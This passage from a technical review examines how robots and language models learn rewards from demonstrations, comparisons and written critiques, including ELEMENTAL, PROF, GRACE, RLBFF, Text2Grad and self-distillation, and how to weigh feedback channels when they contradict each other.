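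Removing the revision step lowered the score from 8.49 to 5.05 on the Ant and from 22.97 to 0.02 on the Allegro Hand. The evidence that the images help is mixed. Without them, the robot never opened the cabinet, but the Ant still scored 8.16. Chen and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4o images of random behaviour, such as a humanoid falling over, while IRL still used the good demonstrations. They report a significant drop in performance, but on the pole task this version scored 269.46, more than any other method.

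The 41.3% gain in generalisation is also relative. GPT-4o might have memorised the public IsaacGym rewards, so the researchers changed the Ant task in three ways. They reversed the order of the state variables, reduced gravity by about half, and asked the robot to run backwards. ELEMENTAL's gains over Eureka on these variants were 42%, 34% and 65%, an average of 47%. The 41.3% average also includes the 23% gain on the unmodified Ant.

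This experiment tests whether the method can learn a reward for an unfamiliar version of a task, but not whether a reward learned in one setting still works in another, as the mug robot's reward must when someone moves the laptop.

Fitting the weights also takes time. ELEMENTAL averaged 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for Eureka. None of these experiments involved a human demonstrator. The lay summary for the 2025 conference version of *ELEMENTAL* mentions people teaching a real robot to make salad, but gives no figures.

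### PROF: ranking programs without training policies

PROF is designed for offline learning, where the robot can't try anything out until its policy is finished. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, start with a large set of recorded trajectories of mixed quality and a single expert trajectory. None of them has reward labels. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives a description of the task and its variables, and writes five complete reward programs, including the weights.
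2. A ranking procedure scores each program on the recordings.
3. GPT-4o compares the code of the best and worst programs, explains why the best one is better, suggests improvements and rewrites it. It does this five times independently, using a tool called TextGrad, which treats written suggestions like the gradients that guide the training of a neural network.
4. The new programs join the old ones, and the ranking starts again. The researchers used one round of rewriting for simple tasks and two for harder ones.

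The best program then labels every recorded step with a reward, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy on the result.

The expert trajectory affects the reward only through the ranking. GPT-4o never receives the trajectory itself. For each program, the procedure calculates the expert's total reward R(expert) and sets a threshold 1% above it:

λ = R(expert) + 0.01 · |R(expert)|

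It also makes 10,000 noisy copies of the expert trajectory by adding small random errors to the observations and actions. It leaves the last step unchanged, because that step often determines whether the task succeeded. The program's dominance score is

S = ½ · (share of recordings with R ≤ λ) + ½ · (share of noisy copies with R < λ)

A program therefore scores well if hardly any recording or noisy copy earns more reward than the expert. This assumes that the expert is at least as good as everyone else in the data, and that random errors make the expert's behaviour worse. The 1% margin allows for other trajectories that are about as good as the expert's.

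In their experiments, Sun and colleagues knew the expert demonstrations were good. For the locomotion and robot-hand tasks, they picked the recording with the highest true reward, and for the maze tasks, they picked one that reached the goal. Someone with a real robot and no true reward couldn't choose a recording this way.

A useless program can also get a perfect score of 1. For example, a program could give one point for every step, whatever the robot does. If all the recordings are equally long, they all get the same total as the expert and fall below the threshold. GPT-4o is unlikely to write such a program, but the example shows that the score doesn't measure how well a program separates good behaviour from bad.

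### PROF's benchmark results

Sun and colleagues used 23 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table gives averages calculated from their totals. SEABO and OTR reward behaviour for resembling the expert trajectory. All four methods used the same learning algorithm.

| Source of the reward | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Ant in a maze (6) | Robot hand (8) |
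|---|---|---|---|
| PROF | 80.5 | 68.2 | 18.8 |
| SEABO | 79.3 | 66.8 | 19.2 |
| OTR | 75.1 | 64.0 | 15.3 |
| True reward | 76.9 | 63.0 | 14.6 |

PROF did about as well as SEABO, and on many of the datasets the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The comparison slightly favours PROF, because its recommended number of rewriting rounds is the one that worked best on the same tasks.

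For the robot hand, Sun and colleagues report an average improvement of 102.3% over the true reward. As with ELEMENTAL, this is an average of relative gains. One dataset contributes a gain of 400% because its score rose from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 100-point scale. The total score for the robot hand rose by 29%.

In the maze, the true reward is a single point for reaching the goal, while PROF's program is a dense reward that also counts progress along the way. Beating the true reward therefore doesn't mean that PROF's program captures the task better than the designers' reward does.

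More rewriting eventually made the results worse. In a third round on one walking dataset, GPT-4o used two variables that the system never supplied and penalised harmless changes in posture. The dominance score rose, but the trained policy scored 77.8, compared with 82.4 with the one-round program. On one maze dataset, the third-round program added random noise to the reward for moving forward, and its dominance score also rose.

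Even the better walking program contains two mistakes, although its policy did well. The comments describe one term as a reward for the change in the robot's position, but the code uses the change in its speed. The program also penalises the robot for holding its torso higher than 1 metre, the limit given in the task description, whereas the simulator's code allows up to 2 metres. The expert trajectory corrected neither mistake because the ranking only compares total rewards, and both terms add little to them. A torso height of 1.2 metres reduces the reward by 0.2 points per step, while the main term gives 5 points for every metre per second of forward speed.

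### When the text asks for speed and the demonstrator moves slowly

Suppose the person writes, "Bring my coffee as fast as you can," but demonstrates a slow path that keeps well clear of the laptop. Each delivery gets one score for speed and one for clearance, both from 0 to 1. The demonstration scores (0.2, 0.6).

In ELEMENTAL, GPT-4o would probably choose speed and clearance as features, each with a starting weight of 0.5. Suppose the policy trained on these weights delivers the mug with feature values of (0.8, 0.4). Subtracting these from the demonstration's values gives (−0.6, +0.2), which becomes (−0.75, +0.25) after dividing by 0.8. Adding this to the starting weights gives (−0.25, 0.75), so after one update the reward penalizes speed, even though the user asked for it.

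If the next policy is slower than the demonstrator, the weight on speed will rise again. GPT-4o might then replace speed with a feature for moving at roughly the demonstrated pace. Or it might drop the speed feature if the weight on speed is close to zero, since the prompt advises it to consider discarding such features. In either case, the demonstration would override the only thing the person asked for in words.

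In PROF, GPT-4o writes the weights after reading the request, so most of its programs will reward speed. Suppose it writes two programs that both rank the demonstration above all its noisy copies, and the data contain six fast deliveries with (0.8, 0.3) and four slow ones with (0.2, 0.3).

| | 10 × speed + 10 × clearance | 5 × speed + 20 × clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 8 | 13 |
| Fast recordings | 11 | 10 |
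| Slow recordings | 5 | 7 |
| Dominance score | 0.7 | 1.0 |

PROF picks the program that gives speed less weight, but that program still rewards the robot for going faster. A program that penalised speed could also score 1.0, but GPT-4o is unlikely to write one given the request. If the data also included a delivery as careful as the demonstration and much faster, both candidate programs would rank it above the demonstration and lose the same amount of credit. PROF would still rank the programs in the same order, and the person would get no warning that the text and the demonstration disagree.

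| Part of the reward | ELEMENTAL | PROF |
|---|---|---|
| Which terms it includes | The demonstration can change them when GPT-4o revises the features | The demonstration can only select from the programs GPT-4o has written |
| Whether a term is a reward or a penalty | IRL can reverse it | Only if one of the programs reverses it |
| The size of each weight | IRL fits it to the demonstration | The demonstration selects from the sizes in the programs |
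| Thresholds and formulas inside a term | Only through GPT-4o's revisions | Only if one of the programs has a better version |

ELEMENTAL's result is better if the person moved slowly because the mug was full, while PROF's is better if the reason was that the arm was hard to steer. Neither method tests which explanation is true.

### Missing terms and flawed demonstrations

Reweighting can't recover a term that the code leaves out. Suppose GPT-4o writes features for path length and whether the mug arrives, but not for distance to the laptop. The person demonstrates a 1.2-metre curve around the laptop. IRL can adjust the weight on length until the robot also travels 1.2 metres, but that path may pass over the laptop.

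ELEMENTAL's revision step might not catch this, because the numbers it gives GPT-4o cover only the features already in the code. The demonstration and the policy now match on all of those features, so the only remaining clue is in the images. PROF gives GPT-4o even less information. A missing term may lower the dominance scores, but PROF's feedback doesn't identify which recordings caused the problem.

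*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model more specific evidence and needs no description of the task. The language model writes programs that should give high rewards to states from expert trajectories and low rewards to states from random behaviour. It then revises the code using states that the program scored badly, so the demonstrations can change formulas and thresholds as well as weights. GRACE also trains a policy on the best program and adds the policy's behaviour to the low-reward examples, which can expose loopholes that the original data didn't reveal.

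On four simulated robots, policies trained on GRACE's programs from GPT-4o earned 77% to 97% of what policies trained on the true reward earned. Each program took about 2,000 calls to the language model. Because the demonstrations alone determine what counts as good behaviour, a robot trained from slow demonstrations would probably be slow too. If the policy found a better way to do the task than the expert's, GRACE would also treat the better way as an example of what not to do.

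A flawed demonstration can mislead all three methods. If the person's hand shakes while they guide the arm, ELEMENTAL may learn to penalise smooth movement, just as it penalised the humanoid for staying upright. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ELEMENTAL relies on good demonstrations, but their test with random images doesn't show how flawed demonstrations would affect the weights. If the expert demonstration is poor, PROF favours programs that rank better recordings below it.

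In GRACE's optional cleaning step, the language model picks out demonstrated states that don't help solve the task and treats them as examples of bad behaviour. This could remove a detour the person took by accident. It is less suited to a fault that affects the whole movement, such as a shaking hand.

The robot could also ask for better demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* assumes that people keep a feature fairly constant across demonstrations if they care about it, so they may not have properly demonstrated a feature that varies widely. The robot names the uncertain feature and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. In simulation and in a user study with a Franka arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random. But if a person always moves slowly because the arm is awkward, their speed will vary little, and the robot may conclude that they want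 it to move slowly.

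## Written critiques, demonstrations and comparisons in training language models

Most of the robot learners described so far needed a separate program to turn a sentence into features, weights or code, but a language model takes sentences as input directly. If someone points out a false date in its summary, it will often correct the summary in its next message. That correction doesn't change the model's parameters, so the same mistake can reappear for the next user. To make the correction last, training has to use the critique to update the parameters.

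*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that demonstrations and comparisons carry over from robotics to language models almost unchanged. The prompt x replaces the state, and the answer y replaces the trajectory. The model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Demonstrations are example answers, and supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each of their tokens. Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt are used with the Bradley-Terry model to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r(x, y).

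Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. If π₀ is that starting model and β is the size of the penalty, the ideal result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This formula is the Boltzmann-rational model multiplied by the starting model's probabilities, with 1/β as the rationality coefficient. If people's example answers follow the same formula, they are evidence about a reward, so inverse reinforcement learning is possible here too. The calculation assumes a known list of available answers, a familiar limitation that Zeng and colleagues note.

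### A summary with a false date

Suppose a post says that a museum opened in 1962 and closed for repairs in 2019. A language model writes two summaries:

- Summary A: "The museum opened in 1926 and closed for repairs in 2019."
- Summary B: "A museum has closed."

The person prefers A because it covers more, but adds, "The museum opened in 1962, not 1926."

The comparison alone trains the reward model to score A above B, even though A contains a false date. The reward model can fit this choice by rewarding coverage, as the person intended, or by rewarding any summary that contains dates, true or false. In the second case, dates are a spurious feature, like the colour of the large red box, and a language model trained on this reward might learn to invent them.

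The critique rules out the second explanation, provided that training uses it. Researchers have converted critiques in several ways:

| Conversion | What the critique becomes | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | A new summary with "1962" | Raises the probability of every word in the new summary |
| Yes/no criteria | "Accuracy of information: no" | A reward model learns to mark A down for accuracy only |
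| Labels on words | −1 for "1926" | Lowers the probability of "1926" |
| Self-distillation | New probabilities for the words of A | Lowers the probability of "1926" and raises that of "1962" |

### Turning a critique into an example answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, collected all three channels for the same 5,000 Reddit posts. A model from the GPT-3 family wrote three summaries of each post. An annotator chose the better of two, described the most important shortcoming of the third, and wrote an ideal summary. The critiques became training data as follows:

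1. The model received the post, its summary and the critique, and wrote five new versions.
2. The same model estimated how likely each version was to have incorporated the critique, averaged over five wordings of the question. The program kept the version with the highest average.
3. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen version from the post alone, since a user's request comes without a critique.

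A reward model trained on the comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries. The method that combined the channels used the model trained on rewrites to produce its 64 summaries. Evaluators then compared each method's summaries with human-written ones.

| Source of the summary | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on those first summaries | 27.3% |
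| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on rewrites from critiques | 31.3% |
| Rewrites and comparisons together | 50.8% |

Comparisons alone did better than the first four methods and worse than the combination. Critiques and comparisons therefore seem to complement each other, but the benefit is smaller than the jump from 31.3% to 50.8% suggests. The combined method chose from 64 summaries while the critique method produced one, and the 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation against different competitors. The critiques also don't account for the whole rise from 22.5% to 31.3%, since training GPT-3 on the first summaries reached 27.3% without human feedback. Rewrites beat human-written summaries by 2.4 points, which is about the standard error of that difference.

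The rewrites were often faulty. The chosen version addressed the main point of the critique in only 57.4% of cases, compared with 30.8% for rewrites by a model that hadn't received the critique. In the museum example, a rewrite that kept "1926" would become a demonstration of the mistake. The selection step helped only a little. Evaluators preferred the selected rewrite to a random one 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest rewrite to a random one 65% of the time.

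The source of the critiques also mattered. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), reported roughly human-level summaries from 100 critiques. When Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on 100 critiques from hired annotators, it performed worse than the model that had written the first summaries. They suspect that the earlier critiques worked better because they were written by the researchers, who often specified what the new summary should include. QuickLAP's gains also shrank when the remarks came from real drivers instead of a simulation.

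### Training a model to revise

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to write critiques and to revise answers. More than 7,000 annotators wrote critiques of 81,642 answers, and other people revised 14,461 answers to follow the critiques. These revisions are the closest counterpart to a physical correction, because the person changes the behaviour directly and the critique explains the change.

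At first, the revising model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the critique contained clear suggestions. Human editors leave most words alone, so a model can imitate most of their work by copying. The researchers fixed this with a reward model that receives the critique before it scores a revision. They trained it on pairs in which a good revision was preferred to either the unchanged answer or a revision that ignored the critique.

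In the museum example, one such pair would be the "1926" and "1962" versions of summary A. They differ only in the date, so the reward model can't attribute the choice to coverage or style. The swapped comparisons in pragmatic feature preferences isolate a feature in much the same way, but here a person makes the change by editing the text.

To test whether the critiques mattered, the researchers trained another reviser on the same data without them. On Arena Hard, an automatic benchmark with difficult prompts, the reviser scored 86.4 with critiques and 84.5 without, compared with 85.0 for the unrevised answers. The confidence intervals overlap. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the reviser scored higher without critiques (67.4) than with them (64.4). Critiques probably help most when a general instruction to improve the answer isn't enough to reveal the problem.

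The researchers also used revised answers to about 22,000 prompts as demonstrations. The critiques behind these revisions came from the model that had learned to imitate human critics. Training on the revised answers raised the Arena Hard score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 88.8, but most of that gain can't be due to the critiques, because the first drafts came from a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which already scored 85.0. Training Nemotron on the same revised answers raised its score to 88.4, and even this smaller gain includes the effect of choosing the best of several revised drafts.

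### Turning critiques into yes/no criteria

The critiques from HelpSteer3 can also train a reward model directly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, convert them into criteria that an answer either meets or fails:

1. The language model DeepSeek-V3 lists the criteria in each critique, says whether the answer meets them, and quotes the passage that supports each verdict.
2. A program discards criteria without a genuine quotation, verdicts of "partially" and general remarks about helpfulness.
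3. It then keeps a criterion only if every other annotator of that answer raised a similar one.
4. A reward model receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and learns to predict "yes" or "no".

The reward for an answer on criterion ℓ is

r(x, y | ℓ) = log P(yes | x, y, ℓ) − log P(no | x, y, ℓ)

This resembles Freeform Preference Learning, where annotators compared robot videos on speed or hygiene. But here people criticised each answer separately, so the reward model doesn't need a second answer for comparison. It can learn that one summary is inaccurate even if another is worse overall.

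The third step cut about 1.2 million criteria to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. If only one of three annotators noticed the false date and the others didn't mention accuracy, the program would discard the criticism. This is a weakness for factual errors, which only one careful reader may catch. On average, though, the strict filter helped. A looser one kept nearly three times as many examples but lowered accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of whether reward models recognise the better answer, from 76.3% to 72.3%.

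The next table compares the method with a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons of the same answers. PrincipleBench consists of 487 pairs in which people agreed that one answer met a criterion and the other didn't.

| Accuracy | Comparisons | Criteria | Always "accuracy of information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 78.5% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| JudgeBench | 68.9% | 76.3% | 70.9% |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5% | 91.6% | – |

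For the scores in the middle column, the researchers helped the reward model by giving it the criterion that best fitted each category of test question, which they couldn't do for the Bradley-Terry model. With a single fixed criterion, the reward model's advantage on JudgeBench fell from 7.4 points to 2.0. On the PrincipleBench questions about accuracy, which are the most relevant to the false date, the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly higher, at 91.5% to 89.4%.

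The researchers also trained a version that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It reached 81.4% on JudgeBench but only 83.8% on PrincipleBench, lower than any of the reward models that score an answer directly. They suspect it gave too little weight to qualities such as clarity because it started from a model trained mainly to get correct answers. The version was also about 100 times slower.

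Training the language model Qwen3-32B with this reasoning version raised its score on a newer version of Arena Hard from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley-Terry model instead gave a score of 47.5. However, the Bradley-Terry model didn't reason before scoring, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the criteria from that of the reasoning.

During this training, the reward model scores each answer on the one criterion attached to that prompt. A criterion's weight therefore depends largely on how often annotators raised it and agreed that it was relevant. Nobody chose these weights deliberately. Clarity, accuracy and relevance came up most often, but people may mention clarity more because unclear writing is easier to notice than a false date.

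### Locating the critique in the answer

A reward for accuracy still applies to the whole summary, although only one word in it is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, attach the critique to particular passages. GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer and quotes its good and poor passages. A smaller reward model learns to do the same. While the language model trains, this reward model judges each new answer, and every token receives a value δₜ of +1 in a good passage, −1 in a poor one and 0 elsewhere. The basic update to the language model's parameters θ is

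Σₜ δₜ · ∇_θ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The gradient ∇_θ is the direction that makes token yₜ more likely, so a value of −1 makes it less likely. In summary A, "1926" would receive −1 and "closed for repairs in 2019" might receive +1. The label doesn't include a replacement for the false date. If the lost probability went to "1936", correcting the model would take another round of feedback.

The researchers tested Text2Grad on the summarisation data from Scheurer and colleagues, so it can be compared directly with rewriting. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that a summary shares with a human-written one.

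| Method | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Text2Grad, critiques from GPT-4o | 0.291 |
| Text2Grad, critiques from people | 0.286 |
| Text2Grad, labels made without written reasoning | 0.275 |
| One score for the whole answer (PPO) | 0.262 |
| Rewriting, as in Scheurer and colleagues | 0.259 |
| Separate labels for most tokens | 0.196 |

Critiques from people and from GPT-4o worked about equally well. Labelling most tokens individually credited or blamed many words that had little to do with the quality of the summary. The poor results of this method suggest that finer-grained feedback helps only if it marks the right words.

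ROUGE-L barely penalizes the kind of mistake a critique is useful for. If the human-written summary differed from A only in giving the correct date, A would share 10 of its 11 words and score 0.91. GPT-4, acting as a judge, also preferred Text2Grad's summaries to PPO's, but human judgements of accuracy would be better evidence.

The reward model's labels were also rough. On these summaries, it found 43% of the tokens that GPT-4o considered poor, so it could easily miss a false date. GPT-4o had also marked 58% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor.

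Written reasoning mattered more for code. Text2Grad solved an average of 66.1% of programming problems, compared with 62.5% for PPO, which gave each program a single score. When GPT-4o labelled passages without first reasoning about them, Text2Grad's average fell to 59.2%, below PPO's.

### Learning from a copy that has received the critique

Self-distillation does without labels and without a reward model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the language model in two roles. The student answers the question, and the teacher is the same model with the feedback f added to its prompt. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates the probability of each token in the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The credit for a token is

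Aₜ = log [π(yₜ | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

In an invented example where each year is one token, the student continues "The museum opened in" with "1926" at a probability of 0.6 and "1962" at 0.3. With the critique in its prompt, the model gives them 0.05 and 0.9. The credit is −2.5 for "1926" and +1.1 for "1962". The other words should have nearly the same probabilities with and without the critique, so their credit is close to zero. Unlike the labels in Text2Grad, this update also teaches the model what to write instead.

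In an example from the paper, Qwen3-8B writes a short program that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities drop mainly at the faulty part of the code, although the feedback doesn't contain a corrected program.

Self-distillation reached 48.8% accuracy on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores several attempts and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. But the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests from running the code. People's critiques can be vague or wrong, so the result is only indirect evidence about learning from them.

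The method can teach only what the model can infer from the feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the teacher isn't trained to interpret critiques. If the person had written only "the opening date is wrong", the teacher would have to find 1962 in the post. If the person had misread the post and insisted on 1926, the teacher might raise the probability of the false date. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on critiques can learn to follow even incorrect ones.

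*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proposes a variant closer to rewriting. The model makes a second attempt after receiving a critique, and training makes its first attempts more like its second ones. Because the model generates new attempts throughout training, the second attempts can improve as the model does.

### Critiques against correct solutions

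In self-distillation, the teacher can receive either a critique or a correct solution, so researchers can compare language feedback with demonstrations while keeping the rest of the method the same. Kara and Ersoy (2026) made this comparison in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, using critiques from a fixed critic model. Training with critiques that followed the steps of the student's reasoning beat training with correct solutions by 5.27 percentage points and GRPO by 16.11.

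Their explanation is that a correct solution usually differs from the student's answer in many ways that don't matter. If the teacher receives the example summary "After 57 years, the museum shut for repairs," it may lower the probability of "opened in" as well as "1926", although "opened in" is fine. If it receives the critique of the date instead, it doesn't lower the probability of the other words.

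This result probably holds only for learners that can already write a good answer once they know what is wrong. A person who wants an unusual style of summary might find it easier to write an example than to describe the style.

### Which robotics findings carry over

The critic's advantage over a correct solution supports a main finding of Masked IRL, that language is useful for limiting which parts of the behaviour the other evidence can change. Text2Grad also supports this finding, with the same warning about inaccurate masks. RLBFF's results are consistent with the finding in Freeform Preference Learning that a reward model learns more from separate criteria than from overall choices, though part of the gain depends on knowing which criterion to apply.

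ReCouPLe trained a reward on large red boxes and then swapped the colours. A comparable test for language models would train a reward model on preferred summaries that happen to contain more dates, then check whether it still favours a dateless summary over one with invented dates. None of the experiments above does this, so they don't show whether critiques prevent the mistake in the museum example.

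They also leave open whether the order of the channels matters. DemPref's theorem favours demonstrations first and comparisons second. Scheurer and colleagues similarly started with example answers and then used comparisons to choose among the results, but they didn't try another order.

The inferences that robot learners draw from what a person doesn't mention haven't been tested directly in language models either. In Text2Grad, a passage that the critique doesn't mention gets a value of 0, and in RLBFF, a criterion that nobody raises produces no training data. Neither method treats an omission as a sign that the person doesn't care. This seems sensible for the annotators in Scheurer and colleagues' study, who were told to name only the most important shortcoming.

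QuickLAP gives each remark its own variance, so an uncertain interpretation counts for less than a confident one. Text2Grad gives the criticized date "1926" a value of −1 whether the critic checked it against the post or guessed. RLBFF uses agreement between annotators as a rough measure of reliability, but only to decide which criticisms to keep, and each one it keeps gets a plain yes-or-no training label.

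## Weighing feedback channels when they conflict

Text2Grad gives every critique the same weight, which does little harm when a person's language feedback, comparisons and demonstrations agree. When they disagree, what the machine learns depends on the reliability assigned to each channel.

In the mug example, hypothesis A is "avoid the laptop" and hypothesis B is "stay near the person". Suppose the person now picks the path that stays near them but passes over the laptop, (0,1), over the one that avoids the laptop, (1,0). They then say that coffee and laptops should stay apart. The choice favours B by a factor of e^β, where β is the rationality coefficient, and the sentence favours A by the assumed factor of nine. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds on A are now 9/e^β.

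| Assumed reliability of the choice | Assumed reliability of the sentence | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | Favours A by a factor of 9 | 0.77 |
| β = 3 | Favours A by a factor of 9 | 0.31 |
| β = 1 | 20% chance that it is uninformative | 0.63 |
| β = 3 | 20% chance that it is uninformative | 0.18 |

The person gave the same feedback in all four rows. With the factor of nine, the robot switches from A to B at β = 2.2, and neither the choice nor the sentence shows whether this person's β is above or below that.

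### Five causes of a contradiction

Contradictions between feedback channels can arise during annotation in at least five ways, which call for different responses, but a reliability coefficient treats them all as random error.

| Cause | What might have happened | What the robot should learn |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The person pressed the wrong button | A |
| A misheard or vague sentence | The person said "I'm not worried about the laptop", and the transcript lost the "not" | B |
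| A missing feature | The mug in the videos was empty, and the robot has no feature for how full it is | Avoid the laptop when the mug is full |
| A changed mind | After making the choice, the person replaced an old laptop with an expensive one | A, from now on |
| A gap between words and behaviour | The person believes in protecting laptops but always chooses to have the coffee within reach | Whichever the person wants it to follow |

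Repeating the question helps with slips. Three choices of B at β = 1 count as much as one choice at β = 3, and they lower the belief in A to 0.31. That is reasonable if the person's slips are independent. But if the mug was empty in all three videos, the person had the same reason for every answer, so the robot counts one misunderstanding three times.

To recognise that a person has changed their mind, the robot needs to know when they said or did each thing. Bayes' rule, in the simple form used so far, gives the same result whatever order the feedback arrives in, so last week's choice counts as much as today's remark. ROSETTA and FLEX instead treat each new comment as an edit to the current goal. They can follow a change of mind, but a misspoken comment can also overwrite a correct preference.

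More data won't resolve a real gap between what people say and what they do, because both may be stable. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. A car that learned only from their driving would be too bold for them. But words aren't always the better guide, because someone may ask for a degree of caution that they find tiresome once the robot adopts it.

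### Measuring reliability

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that researchers usually leave β at 1 or use one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Yet steering a robot is often much harder than choosing between two videos. They estimate a separate β for each channel in a calibration phase. The person receives a known reward function r′ and gives feedback as if it were their own, and the program finds the β that makes this feedback most probable:

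β̂ = the value of β that maximises Σ log P(c | r′, β)

The sum runs over the pieces of feedback c. For the mug robot, an experimenter could tell people to avoid the laptop and show them 100 comparisons like the one above. The estimate of β would be 1 if they picked the right path 73 times, and about 3 if they picked it 95 times.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulated grids where the colour of each square determined its reward. They calibrated β on four known reward functions, using five pieces of feedback for each. The learner then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated person made many mistakes, the calibrated learner did far better than one with β fixed at 1, and almost as well as one given the true value.

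Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. The probability of a mistake under the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the mug example, a person who holds A picks the wrong path with probability 0.27 at β = 1, 0.05 at β = 3 and 0.00005 at β = 10. At β = 10, a sentence would have to favour A by a factor of 22,000 to offset one wrong click. If the person never makes mistakes, their true reward remains among the best explanations of the feedback at any assumed β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low estimate when an accurate one isn't available.

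That advice is harder to apply when two channels conflict, because trusting one less means trusting the other relatively more. If the true β for comparisons is 3 and the learner cautiously assumes 1, its belief in A rises from 0.31 to 0.77, and it now follows the sentence rather than the comparisons. To be cautious about both channels, it would have to discount the sentence too, which lowers its belief in A to 0.63.

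A low estimate of β can also lead the program to ask for the wrong feedback. When simulated people answered comparisons very reliably but gave poor demonstrations, a program that assumed β = 1 for both underrated the comparisons and learned less. Ghosal and colleagues also found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable at both, because a very noisy demonstrator can choose among many movements that reveal little about the reward. DemPref's rule of collecting demonstrations first is therefore a poor guide when people struggle to give them.

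Fitting β doesn't turn a systematic bias into random noise. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who focused mainly on intense moments, or who were too optimistic. A fitted β improved learning for the first two biases but not for optimism. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one with an exact model of the bias. A stable gap between words and behaviour may well be closer to a bias than to noise.

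In their user study, only seven participants gave demonstrations and comparisons for five assigned reward functions. The controls were deliberately slippery to make the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to use.

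The same procedure could measure language, which wasn't one of the channels. Suppose people with a known preference make 20 remarks, and the system's interpretation favours the right hypothesis for 18 of them. The estimated factor is 18 to 2, or nine, but with so few remarks its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 35. If β = 1 for the choice, the belief in A could then be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.93, so 20 remarks aren't enough to settle the conflict. The estimate would also apply only to that combination of speakers, speech recogniser and language model.

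A robot can also learn how reliable a person's feedback is during normal use. Ghosal and colleagues suggest doing this by averaging over the possible rewards instead of assigning a known one. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for β = 1 and β = 3 for the person's choices. After the sentence about the laptop and the choice that contradicts it, the belief in A is 0.63, and the probability that β = 1 has risen from 0.50 to 0.70. The contradiction lowers the robot's estimate of how reliable the choices are, but not its estimate for the sentence, because the factor for the sentence is fixed. If both were uncertain, the robot would need more feedback to find out which was unreliable.

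### Contradictions that don't raise doubt

A person who hears two conflicting reports normally becomes less sure of the facts. The Gaussian update in QuickLAP doesn't behave this way. For a feature with prior precision Λ and language variance σ², the variance of the weight after a correction is

1 / (Λ + 1/σ²)

The push and the spoken shift don't appear in this formula, so the variance is the same whether or not they agree. With Λ = 1 and σ² = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5. The push never affects the variance because its term in the logarithm is linear. All the added certainty comes from GPT-4o's confidence in its interpretation of the remark.

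QuickLAP doesn't act on this variance. The algorithm in the paper by Abi Nader and colleagues passes only the new weights to the next correction and sets the prior precision from the new mask each time. But a robot that used the variance to decide when to slow down or ask for help would be misled, because the variance is no higher after a contradiction than after agreement.

The learner can avoid this by allowing for the chance that a remark has nothing to do with the feature. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the proposed shift is unrelated to what the person wants, in which case it is equally likely to be any value from −3 to 3. The next table compares the variance with and without this allowance.

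| Push | Spoken shift | Variance in the simple update | Variance with a 20% chance of irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| −2 | +2 | 0.50 | 1.34 |

In the last row, the robot is less certain than before the correction, as it should be. It also mostly follows the push, lowering the weight by 1.8, because the model assumes that only the remark could be irrelevant. That would be the wrong conclusion if the driver's hand had slipped. A model that allowed for both errors would give a distribution over the weight with two separate peaks, one for each explanation.

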